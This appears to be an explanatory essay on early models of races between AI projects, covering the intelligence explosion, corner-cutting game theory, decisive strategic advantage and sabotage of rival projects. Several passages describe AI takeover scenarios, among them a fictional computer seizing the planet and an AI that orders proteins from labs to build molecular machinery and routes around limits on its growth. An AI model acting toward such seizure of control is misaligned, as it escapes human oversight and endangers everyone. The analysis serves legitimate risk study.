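# Early Models of Races Between AI Projects, 2009 to 2013

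## The writers, the period and the ideas they started from

An AI race is a contest in which several projects, run by companies or states, compete to be the first to build some very powerful AI system. Between 2009 and 2013, a few researchers in California and Oxford did some of the first sustained work on how such a contest might go. Nobody at the time knew how to build such a system or when it would be built. The researchers worried that a project could save time by skipping safety work, that the project that skipped the most might win, and that everyone else would then have to live with the system it built. Some of them also thought the winner might come to dominate the world.

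### Two small institutes

Nearly all of this work came from two places. One was the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit that Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. Its writers on races were Yudkowsky, Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser. In December 2012 Singularity University acquired the institute's conference, the Singularity Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organisations. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, on 30 January 2013. Most of the institute's texts on races appeared under the old name.

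Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues (2010) wrote in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* that their institute was too small to do all the needed research and could only "get the ball rolling". The paper mentions races in a single clause, which lists among the subjects worth studying how to avoid an arms race won by whichever competitor is most willing to give up safety for speed.

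The other place was the Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom founded at Oxford University in 2005, at first for three years. Anders Sandberg was one of three salaried researchers who worked under Bostrom in the early years, and he recalls in *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) that they sometimes took on less relevant work to pay the bills. Their first large project was on the ethics of human enhancement. AI became central almost by accident. Bostrom began a book on existential risk in 2009, and its chapter on AI grew into *Superintelligence*, a bestseller in 2014. The institute held its first conference devoted to AI in January 2011 and, at about the same time, hired Stuart Armstrong, who had been at a company called InhibOx. The institute closed on 16 April 2024.

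The two groups overlapped a good deal. In 2006 the Oxford institute started a group blog, *Overcoming Bias*, which later became the personal blog of Robin Hanson, an economist and a research associate of the institute. Hanson was the main critic of the Singularity Institute's view of AI. He and Yudkowsky argued in public over whether one project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. MIRI (2013) republished the exchange as a book, with guest posts by Shulman and the economist James Miller.

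Writers in the field acknowledged that it was speculative. Yudkowsky and colleagues conceded that since nobody knew how to build an AI with human-level intelligence, nobody could be very confident that one would arrive within a few decades. They based their case on the size of the stakes and on this uncertainty about dates. They wrote that earlier researchers had underestimated how hard AI would be, but that this did not guarantee AI would never succeed. Sandberg writes that people long regarded the governance of such systems as an eccentric pursuit.

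### Good's intelligence explosion

The underlying idea is older than either institute. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), Good, a British statistician, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, he argued, such a machine would design better machines than people can, those machines would design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. He called this an "intelligence explosion".

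Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention humanity need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control. Many quotations omit this condition, but Gizmodo reprinted the full sentence. Much of the later work on AI safety is about whether anyone can meet the condition, and the work on races is about whether people in a hurry would make the effort.

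The argument gives the direction of change but not its speed, which is most of what matters in a race. A rival six months behind has time to copy the leader if each round of redesign takes years, but may not if it takes days. Yudkowsky and colleagues described two opposing effects on the speed. Every improvement makes the AI better at finding the next one, but the easiest improvements come first, so later ones are harder to find. They expected the first effect to be stronger, at least for a while. So did Salamon (2011), who listed four reasons to expect a fairly rapid change, including that software, unlike brains, can run on ever faster hardware and that people can copy it.

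The idea of a race was also not new. Good's paper opens with a call for haste: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Muehlhauser's *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012) collects other early examples. In 1966 the writer C. Maxwell Cade argued that any major nation led by a superior machine intelligence would quickly rise to world domination, that this alone guaranteed someone would try to build one, and that the process would end in a single central authority over the Earth. In Dennis Feltham Jones's novel *Colossus*, published the same year, the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers, one of which takes control of the planet. The writers of 2009 to 2013 added a closer look at the trade-off between speed and safety, and eventually some mathematics.

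### Friendly AI

"Friendly AI" was Yudkowsky's name for a self-improving AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. He and his colleagues thought a powerful AI was more likely to endanger people through indifference than malice, because an AI with a goal unrelated to human welfare would have other uses for the energy and materials people need to survive.

The hardest part of the definition to satisfy is "stay". An AI that rewrites itself might make a million changes to its own code, and none of them may corrupt its goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues saw some grounds for hope in an analogy with Gandhi, who would refuse a pill that would make him want to kill people because he does not want people killed. In the same way, an AI that starts with good goals and can foresee how a change would affect them should reject changes that would corrupt them. Supplying good goals in the first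 place is still a problem, because human values are complicated, people cannot identify them just by introspection, and they change over time. An AI with the fixed moral code of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

All of this theoretical work is slow, and very little of it makes an AI more capable, so a project could skip it without losing speed. The Singularity Institute nonetheless made Friendly AI its main approach, partly because its staff doubted that the alternative, a restrictive global treaty, would work. They expected the treaty to be hard to enforce because of AI's benefits and the competitive advantages it would bring. Some of them hoped that a careful small team might build a Friendly AI before anyone else built a different kind.

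### Singletons and decisive advantages

Bostrom later described a more general version of Cade's "single supreme central authority". In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2005) defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. The agency can prevent any internal or external threat to its existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over major features of its domain, such as taxation and the division of territory.

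The definition is deliberately wide, covering a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine that nobody could thwart, and even a moral code that everyone followed and enforced. Bostrom thought a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. A good one could solve coordination problems that separate powers cannot, and he lists dangerous arms races first among these. A bad one would be worse than a bad state, because no neighbour would be left to overtake it, invade it or take in its refugees. With good enough surveillance, it might last for ever. He thought it more likely than not that life from Earth would eventually form a singleton.

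A singleton would end arms races, but it could itself arise when someone wins one. Bostrom wrote that a singleton was a plausible outcome if one agency gained "a decisive lead" through a breakthrough in AI or molecular nanotechnology, since it could then stop others from catching up. He also warned of a "decisive technological advantage" that a state or a small group might use to harm everyone else or seize enormous resources.

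*Superintelligence* popularised a third phrase, "decisive strategic advantage", meaning a lead large enough to let its holder dominate the world. Most of the early texts on races were written before the term came into wide use, but the idea appears throughout them. The term is still in use; IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, for example, shortens it to DSA and lists nuclear deterrence among the reasons to doubt that even a superintelligent AI would confer one. A decisive strategic advantage differs from a singleton, because its holder might choose not to set up a singleton, or might try and fail.

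### Why both sides cut corners

In an extended abstract of April 2011, Shulman and Armstrong gave the usual explanation of why sensible people would race to build something that might kill them. An accident with advanced AI would threaten everybody, while the benefits of building it first would go mostly to the winner, so each racer takes risks at the others' expense.

In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own. It need not be a good outcome for anyone. In an invented example, two projects, A and B, can each either be careful or cut corners. A careful project always produces a safe AI. A project that cuts corners produces a safe AI 60 percent of the time and a disaster 40 percent, but it is quicker and always beats a careful rival. If both make the same choice, each is equally likely to finish first. A project scores 1 for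 its own safe success and 0 for a disaster. The two dislike each other so much that a rival's safe success also scores 0. The average scores are as follows, with A's first in each pair.

| | B is careful | B cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0.6 |
| A cuts corners | 0.6, 0 | 0.3, 0.3 |

If B is careful, A gets 0.5 by being careful too and 0.6 by cutting corners. If B cuts corners, A gets 0 by being careful, because it always loses, and 0.3 by cutting corners too. So A does better by cutting corners whatever B does, and the same is true for B. When both cut corners, each gets 0.3 instead of 0.5, the chance of disaster rises from zero to 40 percent, and neither can improve the outcome alone.

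The result depends heavily on how much the projects mind losing. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, call this enmity and measure it from 0 to 1, where 1 means that a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster. The table uses an enmity of 1. If enmity is 0.5 instead, a rival's safe success scores 0.5, and two careful projects get 0.75 each. A project that cut corners alone would get only 0.6, so being careful together is an equilibrium. Cutting corners together is still an equilibrium too, because each project gets 0.45 and would get only 0.3 if it alone became careful. Projects with lower enmity can therefore reach the safe outcome, but only if each expects the other to be careful.

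Real projects can choose from more than two levels of precaution, so teams in a race can become less careful without any of them making a single reckless decision. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams might gradually reach an equilibrium, each reducing its precautions a little in response to the others, until none gains from going further.

### The main texts

- July 2009: Shulman, in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (2009), sets out how AI differs from nuclear weapons as a problem for arms control.
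- October 2010: Shulman and Sandberg, in *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), examine the claim that cheap hardware will soon bring human-level AI.
- April 2011: Shulman and Armstrong argue in their abstract that a race between states may be "winner-take-all".
- 2012: Muehlhauser and Salamon review the evidence for an intelligence explosion, in a chapter of the book *Singularity Hypotheses*.
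- 2013: Yudkowsky analyses how much further improvement an AI would gain by spending its abilities on improving itself.
- October 2013: Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman publish a formal model of a race, in which teams gain speed by giving up safety.

Shulman wrote or co-wrote four of the six works, which are mostly conference papers and technical reports. Races are the main subject of only some of them. *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg's summary of his talk with Shulman, mentions races only near the end, where it says that a sudden breakthrough would bring strong first-mover advantages and "incentives to compromise on safety". The 2011 abstract announced a game-theoretic model for the full paper. A model appeared two years later in the eight-page *Racing to the precipice*, which the journal *AI and Society* did not publish until 2016.

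The texts also differ over who is racing. Shulman and Armstrong had governments in mind, and wrote of a state launching an "AI Manhattan Project". A reader commenting beneath their abstract asked whether they should also consider a race between corporations, and mentioned IBM. The 2013 model has only "teams", which could be governments or corporations.

### Three assumptions

The argument that such a race would be both dangerous and decisive depends mainly on three assumptions, any of which could be false even if the other two were true.

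A project's lead can be measured in time or in capability, meaning what its systems can do that its rivals' can't. Shulman and Armstrong suppose that an intelligence explosion turns a small lead in time into an enormous lead in capability, so that a rival a few months behind is many generations of technology behind. If progress stays gradual, or if rivals copy quickly, a lead of a few months may give a project very little advantage.

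The writers also had to assume how much rivals know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues consider three cases: teams know nobody's skill at building AI, not even their own; they know only their own; or they know everyone's. In the model, the first case is the safest. Real rivals learn about each other through rumours, spies and published results, and they also bluff, so none of the three cases fits them neatly. Armstrong and colleagues mention fuzzy information as a possible refinement but leave it out.

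Another starting idea was total victory. In the 2013 model, one team builds the first AI, and whether there is a disaster depends only on that team's precautions. Shulman and Armstrong go further and consider a winner that disarms its nuclear-armed rivals and keeps its monopoly permanently. If the runner-up instead keeps a share of the market, or enough warheads to deter the winner, coming second is less bad, and a project loses less by taking the time to be careful.

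## Why a lead of months might decide an AI race

The 2011 abstract by Shulman and Armstrong contains the clearest early argument that a few months could decide the race, and it is the source of the claims about drones, technological generations and disarming nuclear powers. Shulman's 2009 abstract describes an intelligence explosion so fast that people would have little time to deliberate about it or supervise it. In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, Tomasik (2013) places the 2009 paper at a conference on computing and philosophy in Bellaterra, Spain.

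The argument has five premises:

1. Ordinary military AI, such as drones, does not upset the balance of power between leading militaries. A state that lags slightly can deter or defend with older weapons, including nuclear ones.
2. An intelligence explosion would multiply the rate at which a state develops new capabilities.
3. A rival a few months behind would therefore be many technological generations behind until its own explosion began.
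4. A gap of many generations is much more likely than a gap of one to let the leader safely disarm nuclear-armed rivals.
5. A government project could reach the explosion months or years before its competitors.

If all five hold, finishing a few months early could bring a monopoly on military power. States that distrust their rivals, or want such power for themselves, then have a strong reason to advance their research and to keep any system capable of an intelligence explosion under government control. The argument also assumes, though Shulman and Armstrong do not say so, that other states will not interfere during those months.

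Some people at the time found the reasoning natural. Tomasik quotes the philosopher David Chalmers, who had discussed the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the American military academy. The group agreed that the armed forces would not try to prevent it, because doing so would only make a foreign power more likely to get there first. Tomasik wrote that whoever builds the first AI "can take over the world". Shulman and Armstrong were more careful, and made their conclusion depend on a large speed-up.

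Later writers have continued to make this argument. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, writes in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence will give a decisive military advantage. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes his view that months could matter so much because, in a rapid intelligence explosion, they could separate roughly human-level systems from substantially superhuman ones.

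### What three months could be worth

Suppose an intelligence explosion makes technical progress 50 times faster. A project that starts its explosion three months before its rival makes 50 × 0.25 = 12.5 years of ordinary progress before the rival starts. If the rival then speeds up just as much, it stays three months behind, which at the new pace is still 12.5 years of ordinary progress.

If a project's progress speeds up by a factor of *k*, a lead of *L* years is worth *k* × *L* years of ordinary progress. The speeds below are only illustrations.

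| Speed-up | Lead of 3 months | Lead of 1 year | Lead of 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 10 years | 40 years |
| 50 times | 12.5 years | 50 years | 200 years |
| 200 times | 50 years | 200 years | 800 years |

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a paper on AI and national security by Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, uses a tenfold speedup as its example. At that speed, a three-month lead equals two and a half years of progress at the earlier pace, which few people would call many generations.

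Even 12.5 years may not be enough. Shulman and Armstrong do not define a technological generation. If one lasts two years, the leader is about six generations ahead. But militaries replace submarines and fighter aircraft much more slowly, and if a generation of those takes ten years, the leader is only about one ahead, a gap that Shulman and Armstrong think unlikely to be decisive. A project with a three-month lead would need a 200-fold speed-up to get five such generations ahead. So a lead of months gives a gap of many generations only if the acceleration is enormous or the generations are short. How large the acceleration could be depends on how much an AI gains by working on its own improvement, which is disputed.

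### The evidence from nuclear tests

Shulman and Armstrong looked at the first nuclear tests to judge how far ahead one government might get. The United States tested a bomb in 1945, the Soviet Union in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The gap between one country and the next was always at least three years. The two quickest followers also had help, since Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project, the American wartime programme to build the bomb, and Britain had formally taken part in it.

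These dates are decent evidence that a lead of years is possible in a technology that governments badly want, even when secrets leak. But they cover only one technology, and what slowed the followers down may have no close counterpart in AI. Shulman and Armstrong note elsewhere in the text that nuclear weapons need rare radioactive materials and large specialised equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled researchers and computing hardware. They say this to explain why treaties on AI would be hard to verify, but it also weakens their use of the test dates. If producing the radioactive materials was the slow part, a rival in AI might follow much sooner than the Soviet Union did.

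The American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949 is an awkward case for the argument, because the United States neither disarmed the Soviet Union nor stopped it from building a bomb. Shulman and Armstrong mention the monopoly only as a comparison. They write that after an intelligence explosion with a large speed-up, the leader could secure its position with far less expense and loss of life than the United States would have needed to keep its monopoly. On their view, the United States might have kept it, but only with enormous expense and loss of life. The United States had few bombs for most of those years, and its opponent was a vast country with a large army.

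One can read the episode as a lead of a single generation, and its outcome then fits the argument, since one generation was not enough. But it doesn't support the more important claim that many generations would be enough. For evidence of that, Shulman and Armstrong planned to look at how the Industrial Revolution affected military power. Industrial states did fight opponents with far less advanced weapons, but none of those opponents could reply with a nuclear strike.

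The American nuclear monopoly also shows that a leader must be willing to use its advantage. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes to stop the Soviet Union's rise. The American government did not carry them out, and its monopoly ended.

### From faster research to finished weapons

Shulman and Armstrong's view of drones was reasonable in 2011 but is now dated. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) expects AI to bring a "profound reordering" of what determines military power. If he is right, a leader in AI starts to gain an advantage before any intelligence explosion, and its rivals get an earlier warning. The nuclear half of the premise still holds, because a state that is losing a drone war can threaten a nuclear strike.

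Ferguson adds that much will depend on whether the United States and Europe can reverse the decline of their defence and industrial sectors. This matters for Shulman and Armstrong's argument too, because industry has to turn the results of faster research into weapons. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper on artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can), sets out a sceptical view of this step. On that view, military strength depends mainly on how many of the most important weapons a country has, and robotics is improving too slowly for AI to transform manufacturing in the short term.

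Suppose a new weapon normally takes ten years, six for research and design and four for testing and production. If AI makes only the research and design 50 times faster, those six years shrink to about six weeks, but the other four years remain. The weapon then takes 4.12 years, so progress in finished weapons is only about 2.4 times faster. A three-month lead is worth about seven months of ordinary progress in weapons, compared with 12.5 years in the first example.

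The first of two replies to this is that AI could speed up production as well. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* lists the automation of key industries and an explosion in production capacity among the ways powerful AI could lead to a decisive strategic advantage. That would help, but the first automated factories would take time to build. Even Aschenbrenner, in a passage the paper quotes, expects older militaries to become hopelessly outclassed "within a matter of years", which is much longer than a lead of months.

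The other reply is that some weapons are mostly software. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a state's critical infrastructure, and a leader could use one soon after writing it. But the paper puts this among the weapons that would give sweeping advantages without cancelling the victim's nuclear deterrent. The weapons a leader could make fastest are mostly not the ones it would need to disarm a nuclear power.

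### Disarming a nuclear-armed rival

To disarm a nuclear power, an attacker has to destroy or disable almost all of its weapons before it can fire them, and stop any that remain. *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* lists abilities that AI-assisted research might supply. The attacker would need to find submarines and mobile missile launchers. It would also want missiles accurate enough to keep the death toll low, so that its leaders could bring themselves to order the attack, and defences against whatever the victim managed to launch. The essay concludes that such a strike becomes feasible if AI both accelerates military research and makes large space infrastructure, such as constellations of surveillance satellites, much cheaper. The second condition again raises the problem of production.

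The attacker has very little room for error. Suppose the victim has 200 nuclear weapons and the attack has a 99 percent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all 200 is only 13 percent. To raise that to 90 percent, the attacker would need to be about 99.95 percent reliable against each weapon. If missile defence stops nine out of ten of the weapons that survive the original attack, the chance that nothing gets through rises from 13 to 82 percent. This is a good reason to take the idea of many generations seriously, since better sensors, missiles and defences together could achieve what none of them could alone.

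In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Sarah Kreps, Miles Brundage and others, the political scientist James Fearon doubts that even this would work. He argues that the attack would be immensely complicated, and that although an attacker could practise tracking its own submarines, it could not rehearse the whole operation against a real opponent. The defender could use decoys, move its weapons at random, disconnect its systems from outside networks and find other ways to deliver a bomb. Some of these measures would also undermine the calculation above, because one successful deception could save dozens of weapons at once. Fearon concludes that even a state with huge economic and conventional military advantages could not safely invade a nuclear-armed equal.

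Aschenbrenner believes the opposite, that the advantage would be decisive "even against nuclear deterrents". Nobody can rule this out, because nobody knows what a superintelligent system could invent. But Shulman and Armstrong wrote of *safely* disarming rivals, which is a demanding standard. A government would have to risk its cities on a plan from a system that might be only a few months old. Fearon's objection about testing therefore applies even if the plan would succeed, because the leader would not know that beforehand.

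Shulman and Armstrong say only that a gap of many generations is much more likely than a gap of one to make disarmament possible. That could be true even if disarmament were unlikely in both cases.

### Rivals who do not wait

Shulman and Armstrong expected states that feared falling behind to work harder on their own AI, but others thought such states might attack. In a 1997 paper for a Foresight Institute conference, Mark Gubrud argued that fully automated military production would make a confrontation between rough equals unstable. Each side would feel pressure to start building up its forces first, and once those forces were in close contact, the first to strike would have an advantage. The economist James Miller, in *Singularity Rising* (2012), imagined a country that was losing an AI race and launched a nuclear attack, even though it expected to lose most of its own people in the retaliation.

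*Superintelligence Strategy* has the fullest account of how rivals might intervene. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that if one state made a bid for dominance through AI, others would sabotage the project before it succeeded, and that this threat would deter states from trying. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. A rival could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as having insiders or hackers spoil a model's training. If that failed, it could move on to open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, then to physical strikes, and finally to threats against targets unrelated to AI. The authors think data centres would be hard to protect against all of this.

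The speedup that makes a lead valuable also makes sabotage attractive. If progress is about to become 50 times faster, each month of delay takes more than four years off the leader's advantage. A rival three months behind could erase the whole lead by delaying the leading project for three months, without destroying it.

The historical evidence for the theory is mixed. According to *Superintelligence Strategy*, the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But China tested a bomb in 1964, as the Soviet Union had in 1949. In both cases, the United States accepted a new nuclear rival rather than attack to prevent one. Sabotage is less drastic than war, so governments might be more willing to try it, but they would have to notice the dangerous project in time and tell it apart from ordinary commercial work. A fast and secret intelligence explosion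 could be over before they identified it.

The leader can also try to discourage an attack. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the RAND collection, describes three ways to do this: protecting or hiding its facilities, threatening to retaliate, and reassuring rivals, for instance by sharing technology. Retaliation is a weak threat against covert sabotage, because the victim may be unable to prove who did it.

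Mueller's most important point is that a government may attack first if it thinks its rival is about to become capable of a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically impossible. The race could therefore lead to war even if Fearon is right about the technology. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises a similar worry, that rapid progress in AI could leave states unsure of the balance of power and afraid of being overtaken.

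Kreps and colleagues disagree about whether a faster race would make this better or worse. Kreps thinks the greatest danger is a long, murky period before AGI arrives, when states may misjudge each other, and that a faster and more open race could be more stable. Brundage replies that speed is the danger, because competitors under pressure cut corners on safety and security. He also warns that a state which expects to lose its nuclear deterrent may feel compelled to strike. Much depends on whether a fast race could be open. If Shulman and Armstrong are right that a lead of a few months could be decisive, the leader has a strong reason to hide how close it is to AGI.

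## Returns on cognitive reinvestment and the growth of a lead

An AI can use its present ability to get more computing power or find better algorithms, which makes it more able. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) called the amount of further improvement it gains this way the returns on cognitive reinvestment. Good had assumed that machines able to design better machines would set off an intelligence explosion, but Yudkowsky treated this as an open question that depends on how large the returns are. A project with a three-month lead would stay only slightly ahead if returns are low, but could get too far ahead for its rivals to catch up if they are high enough.

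Yudkowsky treated this separately from the possibility of a faster economy. Hanson had modelled an economy in which computers run copies of human brains and output doubles every few months, but that model contains no mind smarter than a person. Yudkowsky also set aside the question of whether governments would intervene. He wanted to know how fast an AI could improve if it tried to improve as fast as possible.

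### Fermi's pile

Yudkowsky introduced the idea by describing the first artificial self-sustaining nuclear reaction. Enrico Fermi's team started it on 2 December 1942, in a stack of uranium and graphite bricks on a rackets court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, which may split other atoms. Each neutron leads to an average of *k* new neutrons, and if *k* is above 1, the number of neutrons grows exponentially. (This *k* is unrelated to the speed-up factor *k* in the earlier table of leads.)

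In Fermi's pile *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes until the team shut the pile down after 28 minutes. The level rose this slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons arrive late, when the fragments left by fission break down further. The rest, called prompt neutrons, arrive at once. For prompt neutrons alone, *k* was 0.9946, so the reaction could not grow until the late ones arrived. Had *k* been 1.0006 for prompt neutrons alone, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second, and the 14 doublings that took Fermi's pile 28 minutes would have taken 1.4 seconds.

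The speed of growth therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on how much it returns, and so does the size of a lead. A pile with a one-second head start would lead an identical one by about 0.6 percent at Fermi's pace and by a factor of about 1,000 at the faster pace.

An AI's prompt gains are those it can make immediately, by rewriting its own software or taking over more existing computers. Its delayed gains have to wait for things like new chip factories. Yudkowsky did not offer the nuclear pile as an argument that AI would behave the same way. He noted that an AI might look for a way around whatever is slowing it down, which uranium bricks cannot do with a control rod.

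### Fizzle, combustion and explosion

Yudkowsky described three possible outcomes, which he regarded as points on a spectrum.

If *k* is below 1, the result is an "intelligence fizzle". Many computing problems need exponentially more work for each equal gain in performance, so an AI that invests an amount of work *w* in itself gets back only about log *w*. If *w* is 1,000, the first return is 3, using base-10 logarithms. Reinvesting it raises the return to about 3.0013, and further rounds add almost nothing. In this scenario, people could build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies would achieve only a little more than one copy would and would not be worth their cost.

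If *k* is slightly above 1, there is an "intelligence combustion". This resembles the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades as people reinvest what they gain. AIs gradually take over more of the work and growth speeds up smoothly, but no single AI contributes more than a tiny share. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson, but noted that Hanson had not confirmed the description. Hanson had predicted that the economy's doubling time would fall to between a month and a year. In this scenario, people would have some chance to react.

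The third case, in which prompt *k* is far above 1, is the intelligence explosion. The first AI to achieve lasting returns improves enormously using only software and existing hardware. It can then predict how proteins fold, so it emails designs to laboratories that make proteins to order and uses the results to build molecular machinery and much faster computers. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020 without an intelligence explosion, so that step needed less general intelligence than the scenario suggests.

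### The evidence from human evolution

Yudkowsky's main evidence for high returns was human evolution. If intelligence became exponentially harder to improve, natural selection should have needed far longer for each later step. But the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step from the smaller-brained *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He called this version of the argument "incredibly oversimplified", but thought a fuller analysis led to much the same conclusion.

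He added that farming, science and computers had all brought people large gains, but nobody could reinvest those gains in a bigger brain or faster neurons. An AI could do the equivalent, so he expected its growth to be much steeper than humanity's.

The evolutionary evidence is indirect. Natural selection works by trial and error, so a change that comes easily to it may be hard for an engineer, or the reverse. Only a species that evolved intelligence can study the record, so the steps may look easier than they usually are. Yudkowsky's paper has a section on each of these problems. Even if both have good answers, the record shows only how hard brains were to improve. No early human designed the next generation's brain, so evolution contains no example of the feedback the argument is about.

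Progress in computer chess can look like diminishing returns or exponential growth, depending on the unit of measurement. Yudkowsky noted that exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in search depth and, apparently, in Elo rating, the standard measure of playing strength. But every extra 400 Elo points multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a given opponent. Yudkowsky also noted that chess algorithms had recently improved much faster than the hardware.

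Yudkowsky conceded that nobody understood thinking machines as well as Fermi had understood uranium. Fermi could say which movement of a control rod would make the reaction sustain itself, but nobody knew how hard it would be to improve a general AI by adding resources or changing its algorithms. Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could work out when an intelligence explosion would occur. He hoped to answer a coarser question, whether self-improving AI would fizzle or take off at all. To make progress, he proposed that each side write down its assumed curve of returns so that people could check it against history.

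### What returns do to a three-month lead

A simple equation shows why the curve matters in a race. It is an illustration and does not come from Yudkowsky's paper. Let *x* be a project's capability and suppose that it grows at the rate

d*x*/d*t* = *a* · *x*^*p*

where *a* sets the overall pace and *p* describes the returns. If *p* is 1, a project that is twice as capable improves twice as fast, and growth is exponential. If *p* is below 1, doubling capability less than doubles the rate of improvement. If *p* is above 1, it more than doubles it.

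Suppose that two projects follow exactly the same curve, one of them three months behind, and that neither learns anything from the other. The lead in time is always three months. The lead in capability, measured as the leader's *x* divided by the follower's, depends on *p*:

- If *p* is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1.
- If *p* is 1, the ratio is constant. It equals 2 raised to the power of the lead divided by the doubling time. If capability doubles every year, a three-month lead gives a ratio of 2^0.25, or about 1.19. If it doubles every month, the ratio is 2^3, or 8.
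- If *p* is above 1, the ratio grows without limit, because the leader's capability heads for infinity at a definite date and the follower's does so three months later.

The table starts each project at *x* = 1 and sets *a* so that capability doubles every year when *p* is 1.

| Months since the leader started | Ratio if *p* = 0.5 | Ratio if *p* = 1 | Ratio if *p* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.18 | 1.19 | 1.21 |
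| 12 | 1.14 | 1.19 | 1.56 |
| 15 | 1.13 | 1.19 | 2.30 |
| 17 | 1.13 | 1.19 | 10.6 |

The columns are almost the same at three months, so an observer could not easily tell from the early gap which kind of race they were in. When *p* is 2, most of the divergence comes in the last few weeks before the curve reaches infinity, at a little over 17 months. Nothing real becomes infinite, so *p* must eventually fall, and the practical question is how far ahead the leader gets before it does.

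This *p* differs from Yudkowsky's *k*. A constant *k* above 1 produces exponential growth, which corresponds to *p* = 1, and the size of *k* and the delay in each round determine the doubling time. A short lead could therefore be valuable even if *p* never rose above 1, but only if the explosion were very fast. With *p* at 1 and a doubling time of a year, a three-month lead is an advantage of only 19 percent, far less than the many technological generations that Shulman and Armstrong had in mind.

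### Why improvements might get harder to find

The main objection is that researchers make the easy discoveries first, so the remaining ones are harder. The philosopher David Thorstad develops this objection in detail in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), comparing research to fishing in a pond that no one restocks, where the fish that remain are deeper and warier. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty drugs that American regulators approved. In the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Research productivity in computer chips fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, and chips kept improving at a steady exponential rate only because the industry put in vastly more labour and money.

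Thorstad also stresses that an intelligence explosion requires fast growth to continue while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. World population once seemed to be growing faster than exponentially, and in a 1960 model it reached infinity by 2026, but growth slowed. He argues that supporters of the idea have not produced strong enough evidence for such an extraordinary prediction, though he does not claim that an explosion is physically impossible.

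The usual reply is that researchers in drugs and chips did not get better as their products did, but in AI they might, since the product can do research. Suppose that each doubling of capability makes the next doubling take 2^*h* times as much work, but also multiplies the available research effort by 2^*r*. Then *p* = 1 + *r* − *h*, and each doubling takes less time than the last if *r* is larger than *h*, and more time if it is smaller.

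Thorstad's figure for chips is less discouraging in these terms than it first appears. If chips doubled in capacity every two years, an 18-fold fall in productivity over 43 years covers about 21 doublings, so each doubling was only about 14 percent harder than the one before. If AI were like chips, *p* would be above 1 as long as each doubling in capability added more than 14 percent to effective research effort. AI may not be like chips, and drugs look much worse. But diminishing returns would make an explosion fizzle only if they outpaced the growth in research effort, and for most technologies nobody has had to measure how much that effort grows as the technology itself improves.

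### Measurements from inside the AI companies

By 2026, AI systems were doing a substantial share of the research at the companies that built them, so returns on cognitive reinvestment could be measured. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent staff to the AI company Anthropic for eleven weeks and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The staff interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on models, computing power and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

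Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on METR's main measure, an index combining many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80 percent of the current speed-up. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take part of the conclusion on trust.

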